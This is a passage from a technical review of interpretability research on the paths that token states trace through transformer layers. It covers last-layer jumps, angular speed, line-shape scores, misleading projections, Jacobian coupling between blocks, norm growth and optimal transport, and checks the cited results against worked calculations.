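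The *jump rate* of the last layer is its displacement minus that of the layer before, multiplied by 100, or zero if the difference is negative. On 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must guess a passage's last word, seven of the eight open models had jump rates between 4.6 and 22.2. The eighth, which appears to be Gemma-7B, had a rate of only 0.48, and its largest jump came at the second-to-last layer. Phi-2 has a mild jump at the third-to-last. The researchers attribute these shifts to unusual training. Gemma-7B was trained on a growing share of high-quality text towards the end, and Phi-2's training started from the weights of a smaller model.

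The jump grows as a model trains. In Pythia-12B, the jump rate was 1.1 after a fifth of training, 4.6 after three fifths and 10.0 at the end. In OLMo-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, it rose from 4.9 to 10.3. Two 170-million-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens had jump rates of 1.9 after 20,000 updates and 7.2 after 200,000, so the amount of text is not the only cause.

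To find out whether the jump does any harm, the researchers trained models with an added penalty on displacement. Penalising only the last layer moved the jump to the second-to-last layer. Penalising every layer, with weights that increased towards the end, removed it. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, the last turn fell from about 32 degrees to 5, and most of the first 26 layers turned the state slightly more than they did without the penalty. The researchers' formulas define the last state as the one before the final normalisation, so in these models the last block produced the jump.

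Average scores on nine standard tasks rose from 47.5 to 48.5 for the smallest model, from 55.8 to 56.2 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 60.2 to 60.8 for the largest. These gains are small, and the smallest model's is partly luck. When the researchers retrained that model with ten random seeds, the penalty added 0.41 points on average and lowered the score for three of the seeds. More than half of that gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which the ordinary model's score varied by ten points between seeds. After further training to follow instructions, the largest model improved more clearly, from 4.28 to 4.67 on average across three chat tests judged by GPT-4.

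The researchers suspect that ordinary models rely too heavily on the last layer and underuse the middle ones. One of their results fits this poorly. When they penalised all layers of the smallest model equally, displacement in the middle layers fell by half or more, so those layers turned the state less than in the ordinary model, yet the average score was still 48.3. That score is within the range the ordinary model reached across seeds, so it is weak evidence either way, but the smaller displacement did not noticeably lower it. The experiment does show that models don't need the jump that training produces, since a model trained to avoid it performs at least as well.

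In open models, the final normalisation can add a false jump to raw speed. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a length of about 140 for the last token's final-layer state in Llama 3.1 8B. That is nearly twice the 74 measured before the final normalisation in the instruction-tuned version. One would expect the larger figure after normalisation, where the learned gains set the length.

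### Speed and correct answers

Speed might help separate right answers from wrong ones if it reflected how hard a model works on a problem. Damirchi and colleagues tested this on reasoning and factual questions with several candidate answers. They ran each question with each candidate through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and used speed, acceleration, jerk and other summary statistics to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones.

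Speed did best, and with Llama it beat the model's own choice of answer on some question sets, but not consistently. With Qwen, most of the numbers did better than guessing, but none came close to the model's own accuracy. Following only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or an average over tokens made the results worse. One possible reason is that these are raw speeds, so a candidate can seem fast because its tokens have long state vectors. A more basic limitation, according to Damirchi and colleagues, is that a single number discards the direction of the step. A classifier that read the full step vectors carried over from one question set to another much better.

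Even the full steps don't show where a token is, because two tokens can take the same step from different places. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that motion alone doesn't determine what the model is computing, so it uses the states at selected depths as well as the steps.

### Which accelerations remain once length is removed

In Llama 3.1 8B, raw speed rises in the second half of the layers, but relative speed drops near the middle and the cosines between successive states keep rising. The blocks' additions get longer, but the state they are added to grows faster. Each block responds to the direction of its input, so for most of the second half, successive blocks receive inputs that differ less and less. The general claim that the residual stream accelerates through the layers therefore doesn't hold for this model.

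The acceleration at the very end still appears in relative speed in the Llama models and, across many open models, in angular measures, which the growth of the state can't affect. It is confined to the last block or the last few, and some models, such as OPT, show little of it in any single block. The deceleration at the start, a very large first turn followed by much smaller ones, also remains, although almost any first block could produce it if the embeddings are short.

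It is uncertain how much the late layers of Qwen 3 32B turn the state. They contribute more than the early layers in relative speed, but the triangle formula shows that a state can also have a high relative speed by lengthening without turning. Recording the state's length at every layer alongside raw speed would settle the question. These measurements give the growth factor and relative speed for each path, and the formula then gives the angle. The angle has to be calculated separately for each path, because medians of length and speed over many tokens don't belong to any one triangle.

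## Measuring turns and straightness

Angular speed can't show whether successive blocks move the state the same way, so researchers also compare the steps with one another.

### Three measures of a path's shape

The *mean turning angle* of a path with L steps, d₁ to d_L, is (θ₁ + … + θ_{L−1}) / (L − 1), where θ_l is the turning angle between d_l and d_{l+1}. It is a local measure because each angle compares only two neighbouring steps.

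The *length-to-chord ratio* compares the distance travelled with the distance between the endpoints:

R = (|d₁| + … + |d_L|) / |h(L) − h(0)|.

It is 1 for a straight path and grows as the path wanders. However, a single very long step can bring it close to 1 no matter what the other steps do. Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, ran into this problem with image classifiers that had no residual connections, where the last step was much longer than the rest. They therefore also defined the *line-shape score*, which rescales every step to length one before adding the steps up:

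LSS = L / |u₁ + … + u_L|, where u_l = d_l / |d_l|.

The toy path from (3, 0) to (15, 8) has the steps (0, 4), (3, 4) and (9, 0). Their lengths add up to 18 and the chord is 14.4 long, so R is 1.25. The rescaled steps (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) add up to (1.6, 1.8), which has length 2.41, so the line-shape score is also 1.25. If the last step were (90, 0), R would fall to 1.06, but the line-shape score and the turning angles would stay the same.

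Local and global measures of straightness can disagree. A path around a regular 32-sided polygon turns by only about 11 degrees at each corner, so its mean turning angle is close to that of a straight line. But the path ends where it began, so its chord length is zero and both R and the line-shape score are infinite.

### What unrelated steps score

To find the score of a path with no learned structure, square the length of the sum of the rescaled steps. Each step multiplied by itself gives 1, and each pair of different steps gives the cosine of the angle between them. If c is the average cosine over all pairs, neighbouring or not, then

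|u₁ + … + u_L|² = L + L(L − 1)c,

and therefore

LSS = √( L / (1 + (L − 1)c) ).

Unrelated steps in a high-dimensional space have cosines near zero, so their score is √L, which is 4.9 for 24 layers, 5.7 for 32 and 8.9 for 80. Their length-to-chord ratio is also √L if the steps have equal lengths, and lower otherwise.

A line-shape score therefore means little without the number of layers. A score of 4.25 is what unrelated steps would give in an 18-layer model, but less than half of what they would give in an 80-layer model.

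### Trained paths are slightly straighter than random ones

Aubry and colleagues computed the line-shape score for more than 30 language models on 1,200 prompts from six benchmarks. The average was 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for the same architectures with random weights. In Pythia 12B, the paths also became straighter during training.

These results could suggest that trained models move tokens along nearly straight lines. We can check this by solving the formula above for c, the average cosine between steps, which gives c = (L/LSS² − 1)/(L − 1).

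| Layers | Score of unrelated steps | Average cosine if the score is 4.25 | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.24 | 0.000 | 90.0° |
| 24 | 4.90 | 0.014 | 89.2° |
| 32 | 5.66 | 0.025 | 88.6° |
| 80 | 8.94 | 0.043 | 87.5° |

In a 32-layer model, the average cosine between two steps is only about 0.025, so a typical pair of steps is almost perpendicular. Even such a small cosine affects the score because its effect adds up over many layers. Suppose each rescaled step has a component of 0.16 along one common direction and the rest points in an unrelated direction. Over 32 steps, the common components add up to 5.1, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel and add up to about 5.6. The two sums are perpendicular, so the total is 7.5 and the score is 32/7.5, or 4.25. The path drifts consistently in the common direction, although a much larger part of each step points elsewhere.

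A 32-layer path would also score 4.25 if neighbouring steps met at 67 degrees and all other pairs of steps were unrelated. Each block would then partly continue what the previous block did, but the path would have no lasting direction. The line-shape score is the same for both patterns, so it helps to report the mean turning angle as well, or better, the average cosine between steps one, two, three and more layers apart.

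Image classifiers can follow nearly straight paths. Gai and Zhang measured a score of 1.12 for a five-block residual network that recognised handwritten digits, which gives an average cosine of about 0.75, or an angle of 42 degrees. Their ten-block residual networks for small colour photographs scored about 2.2, with an average cosine of 0.12. These networks are shallower than language models, which lowers their scores, but their steps are much better aligned even after allowing for depth.

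The score for random weights, 6.54, is higher than unrelated steps would give, which is √L, or about 5.8 averaged over the fifty or so models that Aubry and colleagues list. A likely cause is the final normalisation, which their formulas include in the last state. If normalisation shortens the state a lot, the last step points back towards the origin, against the sum of the earlier steps. With 31 unrelated steps and a last step pointing straight back, the score rises from 5.7 to 7.0. If normalisation lengthens the state, the last step points outwards and the score can fall to 4.9.

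This could also have lowered the scores of trained models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final normalisation seems to lengthen the state, so it may account for part of the gap between 5.7 and 4.25. Recomputing the score without the last step would show how much. Any remaining gap would be better evidence for the researchers' explanation, that blocks learn to push in related directions.

They also point out that the score varies little between prompts. This is weaker support than it seems, because tokens share much of each step. If most of a step is the same for every token, different prompts will give similar scores whatever the shape of the shared path.

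### Why an untrained path can look straight

Sarfati and colleagues saw straight, nearly parallel paths in plots of an untrained GPT-2. This is compatible with the high line-shape scores of untrained models, because a plot can make a random walk look straight.

For the trained model, Sarfati and colleagues plotted the paths along the leading singular vectors of the final-layer states, the directions along which the states are collectively largest. They didn't subtract the average state, so the first direction points roughly from the origin to the average final state, which is close to the direction of the average path's chord.

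A path of 24 unrelated steps of length one in 1,024 dimensions, the size of this GPT-2, looks straight when projected onto the line from its start to its end. Because the endpoint is the sum of all the steps, each step moves the path forward along that line by about 1/√24, or 0.20, with a scatter of only about 0.03. The path turns by about 90 degrees at every layer, but the plot shows a steady advance because it leaves out nearly all of the sideways movement. If the untrained plot used the same kind of axes, a random walk would look straight in it.

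The paths can look parallel without being straight. If blocks with random weights push all tokens in much the same way, every path makes the same turns, so the paths run side by side.

Rescaling the steps can also make a plot and the line-shape score disagree. Suppose a path has one step of length 20 and 23 steps of length 1, all in unrelated directions. A plot shows a long straight line with a small tangle, and the length-to-chord ratio is 2.1. The line-shape score is 4.9 because it gives every step the same weight. The plot shows where the state went, and the score measures how similar the directions of the blocks' updates were. For the untrained GPT-2, computing both R and the line-shape score from all 1,024 dimensions would show how much each explanation contributes.

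### Bends that a projection hides or creates

A linear projection, which drops some directions, can hide a real bend. The steps (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) meet at 90 degrees, but without the third coordinate both become (1, 0) and the path looks straight. A projection can also exaggerate a small bend. The steps (1, 0, 10) and (−1, 0, 10) meet at only 11 degrees, but without the third coordinate the path appears to reverse. However, a linear projection can't bend a path that is exactly straight.

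Axes fitted to the path itself can also mislead. Researchers often use the path's principal components, the directions along which the recorded states vary most. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the first component follows half a cosine wave from start to end and the second follows a full one, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth U-shaped curve. These two components hold about 76% of the variance, so the path also appears low-dimensional. A smooth curve in such a plot is therefore not evidence that the model moves its states along a curved surface.

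Fernando and Guitchounts fitted principal components to the states of all layers together and report a curved path in the reduced space. A random walk common to all passages would also produce a curved path. They also used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each 4,096-entry state to two numbers and then approximately rebuilds the state from them. In this two-dimensional space, the average path over 1,000 test passages curved through the early layers, then straightened, and successive layers moved further apart.

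Unlike a linear projection, an autoencoder can bend a straight line or straighten a curved one. This one was trained to reconstruct the states accurately, which did not require it to preserve angles or distances. Because the training loss used squared errors, the late layers, whose states have large norms, counted most. The reconstruction explained much less of the variance in the earliest layers than in later ones. The straightening may therefore reflect how the autoencoder arranged its two-dimensional codes. Computing turning angles from the full states would test this, as would training the same autoencoder on random walks with matching step lengths.

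Random axes are safer for illustrations. Gai and Zhang plotted the paths of their digit classifiers by multiplying the 1,000-entry states by a random matrix with two rows. A random walk stays jagged in such a plot because the axes don't depend on where the path ends.

### Sharp and flat turns in BERT-type models

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* measures turning angles in BERT and related models, which read a text in both directions and learn to fill in missing words. It follows one noun or verb in each of 100 sentences and counts the turns below 80 degrees ("flat") and above 100 degrees ("sharp"). As a baseline, it generates 1,000 paths for each word with the same step lengths but random directions.

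| Model | Layers | Turns measured | Flat | Sharp | R | Baseline R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 6 | 500 | 193 | 0 | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| BERT base | 12 | 1,100 | 25 | 20 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| DeBERTa base | 12 | 1,100 | 21 | 236 | 2.71 | 2.63 |
| BERT large | 24 | 2,300 | 527 | 106 | 10.07 | 4.72 |
| RoBERTa large | 24 | 2,300 | 563 | 23 | 5.05 | 4.62 |

The baseline had no flat or sharp turns in these five models. Its ratios were slightly below √L (2.4, 3.5 and 4.9) because real step lengths are unequal.

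Real steps occupy fewer dimensions than the baseline's, which widens the scatter equally on both sides of 90 degrees. The difference between the flat and sharp counts is therefore more informative than the counts themselves. BERT base has 25 flat and 20 sharp turns, which could be scatter. Scatter alone wouldn't produce the 193 flat turns and no sharp ones in DistilRoBERTa, or the mostly sharp turns in DeBERTa base.

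A push shared by all words could produce these flat turns. DistilRoBERTa has six layers, so each of the 100 words makes five turns. Of these 500 turns, 193 were flat, or almost two per word. If the same two turns were flat for each word, the experiment would have found two properties of the model rather than 193 separate bends. Counting the flat turns at each layer would show whether this happened.

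The counts also depend on the text. In a second experiment, the researchers followed every word in the first paragraph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. In ALBERT large, the share of sharp turns rose from 10% to 41%, while the share of flat turns fell from 19% to 9%.

Nearly all the models had a higher length-to-chord ratio than their baseline, so their paths were more roundabout than random ones. The exception was a small DeBERTaV3 model, whose ratio was 0.10 below its baseline in the first experiment. In BERT large, the path was on average ten times as long as its chord, although flat turns outnumbered sharp ones by five to one. This is possible because, as with the polygon, neighbouring steps can point in similar directions while later steps undo earlier ones.

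*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* interprets such results as evidence that the space of representations is itself curved, by analogy with general relativity. Many of them can be explained more simply. BERT-type models, unlike the GPT-type models in most other studies, normalise the state itself after each addition, so their states keep roughly the same length. This limits the straight-line distance between the start and end of a path, however long the path is. It may also be why paths were more roundabout than random ones in BERT-type models but less so in the survey of GPT-type models, though the two studies used different measures.

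### Rotations in a single coordinate

Fernando and Guitchounts also looked at the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over the 64 recording points, and the curves circled repeatedly. To count the rotations, they added up the changes in direction from one step to the next along each curve and divided by 360 degrees. The average was 10.74 rotations per coordinate, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They concluded that single coordinates trace "unstable periodic orbits".

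A periodic orbit is a path that returns to its starting point and then repeats, and it is unstable if nearby paths move away from it. But almost any sequence that goes up and down will circle in a plot of its rate of change against its value. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the rate is positive and the value rises, and left in the lower half, where the rate is negative and the value falls, so it rotates clockwise.

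We can calculate how many rotations a random walk would make. Let a coordinate have the value a_l at point l, and let its steps s_l = a_{l+1} − a_l be independent normal random numbers with equal variance. The usual numerical estimate of the rate of change, the central difference, is (a_{l+1} − a_{l−1})/2, which equals (s_{l−1} + s_l)/2. Between one point and the next, the plot therefore moves by

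T_l = ( s_l , (s_{l+1} − s_{l−1})/2 ).

The second entry has half the variance of the first, so we stretch the vertical axis by √2 to make the variances equal. This changes the total count by only a fraction of a turn. After stretching, the next movement T_{l+1} equals T_l rotated clockwise by 90 degrees and shrunk to 0.71 of its length, plus independent noise with equal variance in all directions.

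Without the noise, every change of direction would be 90 degrees clockwise. The 64 points give 63 movements and 62 changes of direction, which would add up to 15.5 rotations. The noise scatters the changes symmetrically around 90 degrees, but the count uses the smaller angle between directions, so a clockwise turn of 200 degrees counts as a counterclockwise turn of 160. A clockwise turn exceeds 180 degrees with probability (1 − 1/√2)/4, or 7.3%, and each such turn lowers the clockwise total by 360 degrees. The average change is therefore 90 − 0.073 × 360, or about 64 degrees clockwise. Over 62 changes, this gives 11.0 rotations.

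A random walk would produce about as many rotations as Fernando and Guitchounts measured in the trained model. The agreement to within 0.3 is partly luck, because real steps have unequal variances and are not fully independent. The count also depends on how the rate of change is estimated, and simple differences between neighbouring points would give about 8 rotations for a random walk. Still, a count of around ten is not evidence of an orbit.

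The shuffled control doesn't rule out a random walk. Shuffling the finished points of the plot gives an average rotation of zero for any set of points, because every ordering is as likely as its reverse, which turns by the same amount in the opposite direction. The reported value of about zero suggests that the researchers did this, since shuffling the coordinate's values and then recomputing the rates of change would leave a strong clockwise rotation. Random walks with each coordinate's step lengths would be a better baseline.

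### Straightening along a sentence

Many papers report that language models "straighten" their representations, but these papers usually measure the turning angle from token to token at a fixed layer, not along a token's path through the layers.

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) found in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* that this angle decreases from the first layer to the middle layers of trained models but not of untrained ones. The angle fell further in models that predicted the next word better, and sentences with straighter trajectories were less surprising to the model. In Gemma-2-27B, Hosseini and colleagues found the strongest straightening in layers 15 to 25 and less straightening on random text.

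The paths are still far from straight. The angle starts near 120 degrees, as it would for independent points, and falls by about 8 degrees on average in GPT-2 XL. In the middle layers, the paths therefore still double back from token to token, but less sharply. This helps explain why, in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026), almost none of the direction of one word-to-word step carries over to the next at the layer that works best for prediction.

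King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether the turning angle is related to the model's output. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, they averaged three recent turning angles before each token and compared the average with the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Sharper turns went with higher entropy, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the angle accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

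They then shifted individual states in a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state. When the shift lay in the plane of the last two token-to-token differences, changes in the angle correlated with changes in entropy. Shifts in random directions showed no such correlation. Finally, they trained a small GPT-2 with a penalty on the angle in two middle layers. Its entropy fell modestly, meaning it was more confident, but its error on held-out text was about the same as without the penalty.

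## Explaining growth and straightness from the blocks themselves

In many models, a token's state vector gets longer with depth, and its steps share a small common component that makes the path slightly straighter than a random walk. Vector addition could produce some of this by itself. The rest might come from similarities between the blocks, or from training that tends to produce short paths.

### Growth from addition alone

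By Pythagoras' rule, L unrelated steps of length one give a state of length √L, as Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. To overwrite the state, a later block must write a vector about as long as the state, which after 64 steps is eight times as long as the first step.

If every block instead writes a perpendicular step long enough to turn the state by the same angle θ, the state's length grows exponentially, by a factor of 1/cos θ per block. A turn of just under 17 degrees per block gives 4.5% growth. The steps therefore don't need to point along the state to produce exponential growth, though they do need to get longer.

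Most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Csordás and colleagues say this discourages later layers from taking longer steps to compensate for the growth of the state. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, add that normalising a block's input removes information about the state's length. A block can match its step to the average length across tokens, but the step will be too short for tokens with unusually long states. Weight decay often doesn't apply to the learned gains in the normalisation, so a layer can raise these gains to lengthen its steps without penalty. Franke and colleagues suspect that these gains produce the larger outputs of late layers.

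The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is designed to remove the growth by dividing the running sum by the square root of the number of parts (attention or feed-forward) that have added to it. At the hundredth part, this multiplies the old state by 0.995 and the new output by 0.1. If the outputs are unrelated and equally long, the state keeps a constant length, but the hundredth output's contribution is still only a tenth as long as the state, as in a plain sum.

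### Testing addition against measured growth

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured state lengths in several models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or 4.9-fold in total. If the layers' steps were equal in length and unrelated in direction, the state would have grown by a factor of at most √(41/5), or 2.9.

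The steps in GPT2-XL vary in length, so the researchers also used the measured sizes of the attention and feed-forward outputs. Assuming these outputs were unrelated to the state gave far too little growth, and assuming they pointed exactly along it gave far too much. The outputs must therefore point partly along the state. For example, a step a tenth as long as the state lengthens it by 4.5% if the cosine between them is about 0.41, but by only 0.5% if they are perpendicular.

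The outputs also have to get longer with depth. Each block normalises its input, so the growing state can't be the cause, and Heimersheim and Turner looked for it in the weights. The matrices that determine what attention copies from one token to another grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size to the feed-forward networks, the outputs grew at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43. Later blocks therefore write longer vectors because of their weights.

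The explanation is incomplete, because the random vectors produced much longer outputs than real states do, and no single feed-forward weight matrix grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons did rise from about layer 5 to layer 20. The researchers guess, without having tested it, that exponential growth helps a model discard old information, since it may be easier for a block to outweigh an old vector than to cancel it exactly.

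Some models from EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, instead have states that get shorter over part of their depth. In Pythia-410m, each middle block turns the state by about 26 degrees but changes its length little. If the steps were perpendicular to the state, this much turning would lengthen it by 11% per block, so the actual steps must point partly against the state, with a cosine of about −0.22.

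*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) measures the cosine between each block's output and the state after that output is added. It treats a value near zero as a new feature and a positive value as amplification. But the state after the addition already contains the output. An output perpendicular to the old state and 0.3 times as long has a cosine of 0.29 with the new state, so it would count as amplification. The comparison should use the state before the addition.

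Plain addition doesn't explain the alignment among steps either. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) score models by how quickly the similarity between layers' states decays with the distance between the layers. If updates were perpendicular, a model with L layers would score 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of sixteen models scored lower, by 23–28% in Pythia and 32–44% in Qwen3.5. Neither the persistence of the initial state nor unequal step lengths explained the gap, which they attribute largely to correlated updates. All sixteen models scored below the perpendicular value once they normalised the tokens or removed the direction of greatest variance.

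Figliolia and Millidge tested whether transformers need this growth. They trained models that track the state's length separately and remove the part of each block's output that lies along the state. These models outperformed ordinary transformers, most clearly at large depths. The ordinary models' states became up to 120 times longer. Growth therefore seems to be a side effect of the usual architecture rather than something good predictions require.

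### Blocks that read and write along the same directions

If blocks resemble one another, they could push the state in related directions. To compare blocks, Aubry and colleagues use the Jacobian of each block without its skip connection, the path that carries the old state forward unchanged. For a token whose state before block l is x, this Jacobian is

J_l = ∂f_l/∂x,

where f_l is what the block adds. It describes how a small change in the state changes the addition.

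A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as J = U S Vᵀ. Each column of V is a *read direction*, the matching column of U is a *write direction*, and the matching singular value in S is the strength of the connection between them. A small change of size ε along the first read direction changes the block's output by s₁ε along the first write direction.

The *coupling score* measures whether two blocks share these directions. Take the K strongest read and write directions of block l′ and use them to form a K-by-K grid from the Jacobian of block l:

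A = U_l′ᵀ J_l V_l′.

If the blocks share directions in the same order, A has the singular values of block l on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is

c = 1 − |A − S_l| / (s₁ + … + s_K),

where |·| is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and S_l and s₁ to s_K hold the K largest singular values of block l. Perfect coupling gives 1.

Unrelated blocks can score well above 0. If A is close to zero, the formula gives about 0.68 for ten equal singular values and 0.95 for 410 equal ones, but nearly 0 if one singular value dominates. One model can therefore score higher than another simply because its singular values are more even.

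### How coupling could produce exponential growth

Aubry and colleagues approximate each block's addition as J_l x, which turns the whole model into a product of matrices:

x(L) = (I + J_L)(I + J_{L−1}) … (I + J_1) x(0).

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection. They then assume that all blocks share the same directions, that each block reads and writes along the *same* directions (U = V), and that the strengths don't change with depth. Every factor becomes I + U S Uᵀ, and the product simplifies to

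x(L) = Σ_j (1 + s_j)^L (u_j · x(0)) u_j.

Each component of the starting state grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest-growing component eventually dominates, so the path bends towards its direction and then becomes nearly straight.

Suppose there are two shared directions with strengths 0.10 and 0.01, and a token starts at (1, 3).

| Blocks passed | State | Length | Angle from the stronger direction | Growth per block over the last ten |
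|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 3.0) | 3.2 | 72° | – |
| 10 | (2.6, 3.3) | 4.2 | 52° | 2.9% |
| 20 | (6.7, 3.7) | 7.7 | 29° | 6.2% |
| 30 | (17.4, 4.0) | 17.9 | 13° | 8.9% |

The state starts mostly along the weaker direction and ends mostly along the stronger one, and its growth rate approaches 10% per block. All 30 steps lie within 17 degrees of the stronger direction, so the line-shape score is almost exactly 1. Trained models have an average score of 4.25, and their typical steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so this idealised mechanism could account for only a small component that the steps share.

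Exponential growth depends on the assumption that U = V. Suppose instead that every block reads the second coordinate and writes a tenth of it along the first. The blocks still share their directions perfectly, so the coupling score is 1. But no block changes the coordinate that they all read, so each one adds the same (0.3, 0). Thirty blocks move the state from (1, 3) to (10, 3) in a straight line, and the first coordinate grows linearly. Coupling can therefore produce straightness without exponential growth.

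### Why the linear approximation doesn't describe the path

The approximation f_l(x) ≈ J_l x has a more basic problem. Because blocks normalise their input, a small change along x doesn't change what the block adds, f_l(x), so J_l x = 0. This is exact, apart from a tiny constant in the normalisation, for blocks like Pythia's, whose attention and feed-forward parts read the same state. In sequential blocks, the feed-forward network's response to the attention output leaves a remainder.

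In Pythia, then, the product above predicts that the state doesn't move. The actual step is f_l(x), and a Jacobian at x can't recover most of it. The formula also leaves out the Jacobians for the other tokens, which affect the step through attention. A product of Jacobians describes how a small *difference* between two states changes from layer to layer, which a later section covers. Shared write directions might still align the steps, but showing that would need a different argument.

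Figliolia and Millidge tried an architecture in which the state's length does compound. They multiplied each block's output by the current length of the state, so a longer state received a proportionally longer step. Because outputs often pointed along the state early in training, its length grew exponentially and training became unstable. Normalisation removes this feedback from ordinary transformers.

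### The evidence for coupling

Aubry and colleagues examined more than 30 open models. For the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", they used the last token to compare blocks 9 to 16 with one another. In trained models, the resulting grids had clear diagonals and small values elsewhere. With random weights, a diagonal appeared only when they compared a block with itself. These grids are stronger evidence than the scores because they show the shared directions themselves.

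In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling started low and rose throughout training, most strongly between neighbouring layers. The blocks also had similar directions for different tokens in the same prompt. However, the largest singular values followed no consistent pattern with depth across models, which fits poorly with the assumption of constant strengths.

To measure exponential growth, they computed α_l = ln(|x(l)| / |x(l−1)|) for every layer and then the *expodistance*,

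ED = variance of α_l / (mean of α_l)².

The measure is 0 for exact exponential growth and about 1.5 for a state that starts at length one and receives 32 unrelated steps of length one. Most trained models showed roughly exponential growth, while models with random weights took steps of roughly equal length. In Pythia 12B, the curve of state length across layers changed during training from logarithm-like to exponential, particularly between layers 5 and 20.

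This supports the growth pattern but doesn't show that coupling causes it. The spiral used earlier to compare speeds also has an expodistance of 0, although its steps change direction. Expodistance would also be low if the weights of later blocks simply produced longer outputs, as in GPT2-XL.

Models with higher coupling scored better on standard benchmarks. A straight-line fit to the data accounts for 80% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.8). Coupling predicted scores better than the number of parameters, the number of layers or the size of the state did.

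The correlation doesn't show that coupling improves a model. Many of the models are related (the list includes several sizes of Llama 2 and code models derived from it), so they aren't independent observations. Better data or longer training could raise both coupling and benchmark scores. The coupling score also depends on how even the singular values are, so the correlation may partly reflect this evenness.

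A similar relationship holds in three small image transformers, with an R² of 0.93, but the data points are checkpoints from the same training runs. Accuracy and coupling both rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty that changes coupling.

### Does one block write where the next one reads?

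Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compared the write directions of each block with the read directions of the next. They took the 64 strongest directions of each kind and computed

|U_lᵀ V_{l+1}|² / 64,

which is 1 if the two sets span the same space. Unrelated sets give 64 divided by the size of the state, or 0.016 for a state with 4,096 entries.

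In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.016, almost exactly chance level. It was below chance in Gemma 4 E4B and twice chance in the trained OLMo 3 7B. All three models had a higher value at the last layer. The leading directions of one block are therefore mostly different from those the next block responds to most, although weaker directions could still carry information between them.

This doesn't contradict the coupling result, because the two measures compare different things.

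| | Coupling score | Write-to-read alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Directions compared | Write with write and read with read, in any two blocks | Write in one block with read in the next |
| Skip connection | Left out | Included in the main result |
| Number of directions | 10, or a tenth of all | 64 |
| Strengths | Affect the score | Don't affect the score |
| Text | Token within its prompt | Token on its own, averaged over 1,000 passages |

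In the example where every block reads one coordinate and writes along another, coupling is perfect and write-to-read alignment is zero, so both results can hold in the same model. They can't both hold if each block reads and writes along the same directions, because perfect coupling would then make the write-to-read alignment equal to 1.

With the skip connection, a block that does almost nothing has a full Jacobian close to the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore repeated the measurement without the skip connection, as in the coupling score. The alignment was 0.019 in Llama, still close to chance, but 0.060 in trained OLMo, 3.8 times chance. In OLMo's layers 6 to 14, it reached 0.09 to 0.15. OLMo with random weights was at chance, so training had created some coordination between neighbouring blocks. But the values were far below what exponential growth through shared directions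 would need.

They also compared each block's write directions with its *own* read directions. Without the skip connection, this self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer of Llama, whereas the growth formula requires 1. The measurement ignores sign, so even a high value could mean that the block shrinks those directions instead of amplifying them.

Fernando and Guitchounts ran each last token's state through a block on its own, so attention had no earlier tokens to use, and the Jacobians may differ in a full passage. Nobody has settled how strongly the two results apply to a single model. That would require taking both measures on the same Jacobians, computed in context.

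### Do residual networks take the cheapest route?

The *transport* account starts from the whole cloud of states instead of individual blocks. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one cloud of points onto another with the smallest total squared distance. In the continuous movement that solves this problem, called a geodesic, each point travels in a straight line at constant speed. Gai and Zhang argue that residual networks learn approximately this movement between their first and last clouds.

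The argument depends on the sum of the squared step lengths. Suppose a point must travel 12 units in three steps. Steps of 4, 4 and 4 give 16 + 16 + 16 = 48, while steps of 2, 2 and 8 give 72, and any detour increases the sum. A block with small weights takes a short step, so weight decay puts an upper limit on the sum and should favour straight paths with even steps. Without skip connections, weight decay no longer limits the sum, because a block with zero weights moves every state all the way to zero.

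Gai and Zhang also computed which pairing between the first and last clouds of an image classifier required the least total movement, then counted how many points the network had sent to their assigned partners. The residual network that recognised handwritten digits did this for 96% of points. This is good evidence for simple classifiers, but a network that has learned nothing would also match the pairing if every point moved less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour.

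The argument is weaker for language models. Their blocks normalise the input and then apply learned gains that are often exempt from weight decay, so a block can take long steps without being penalised. The proof also treats each point separately, whereas attention makes a token's step depend on other tokens. The measured paths don't look like geodesics either, since their steps are nearly perpendicular on average and often grow with depth.

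Individual layers could still move the cloud optimally even if the whole path is crooked. For instance, shifting every point by the same vector is always optimal, so if each layer did this in a different direction, every step would be optimal but the path would zigzag.

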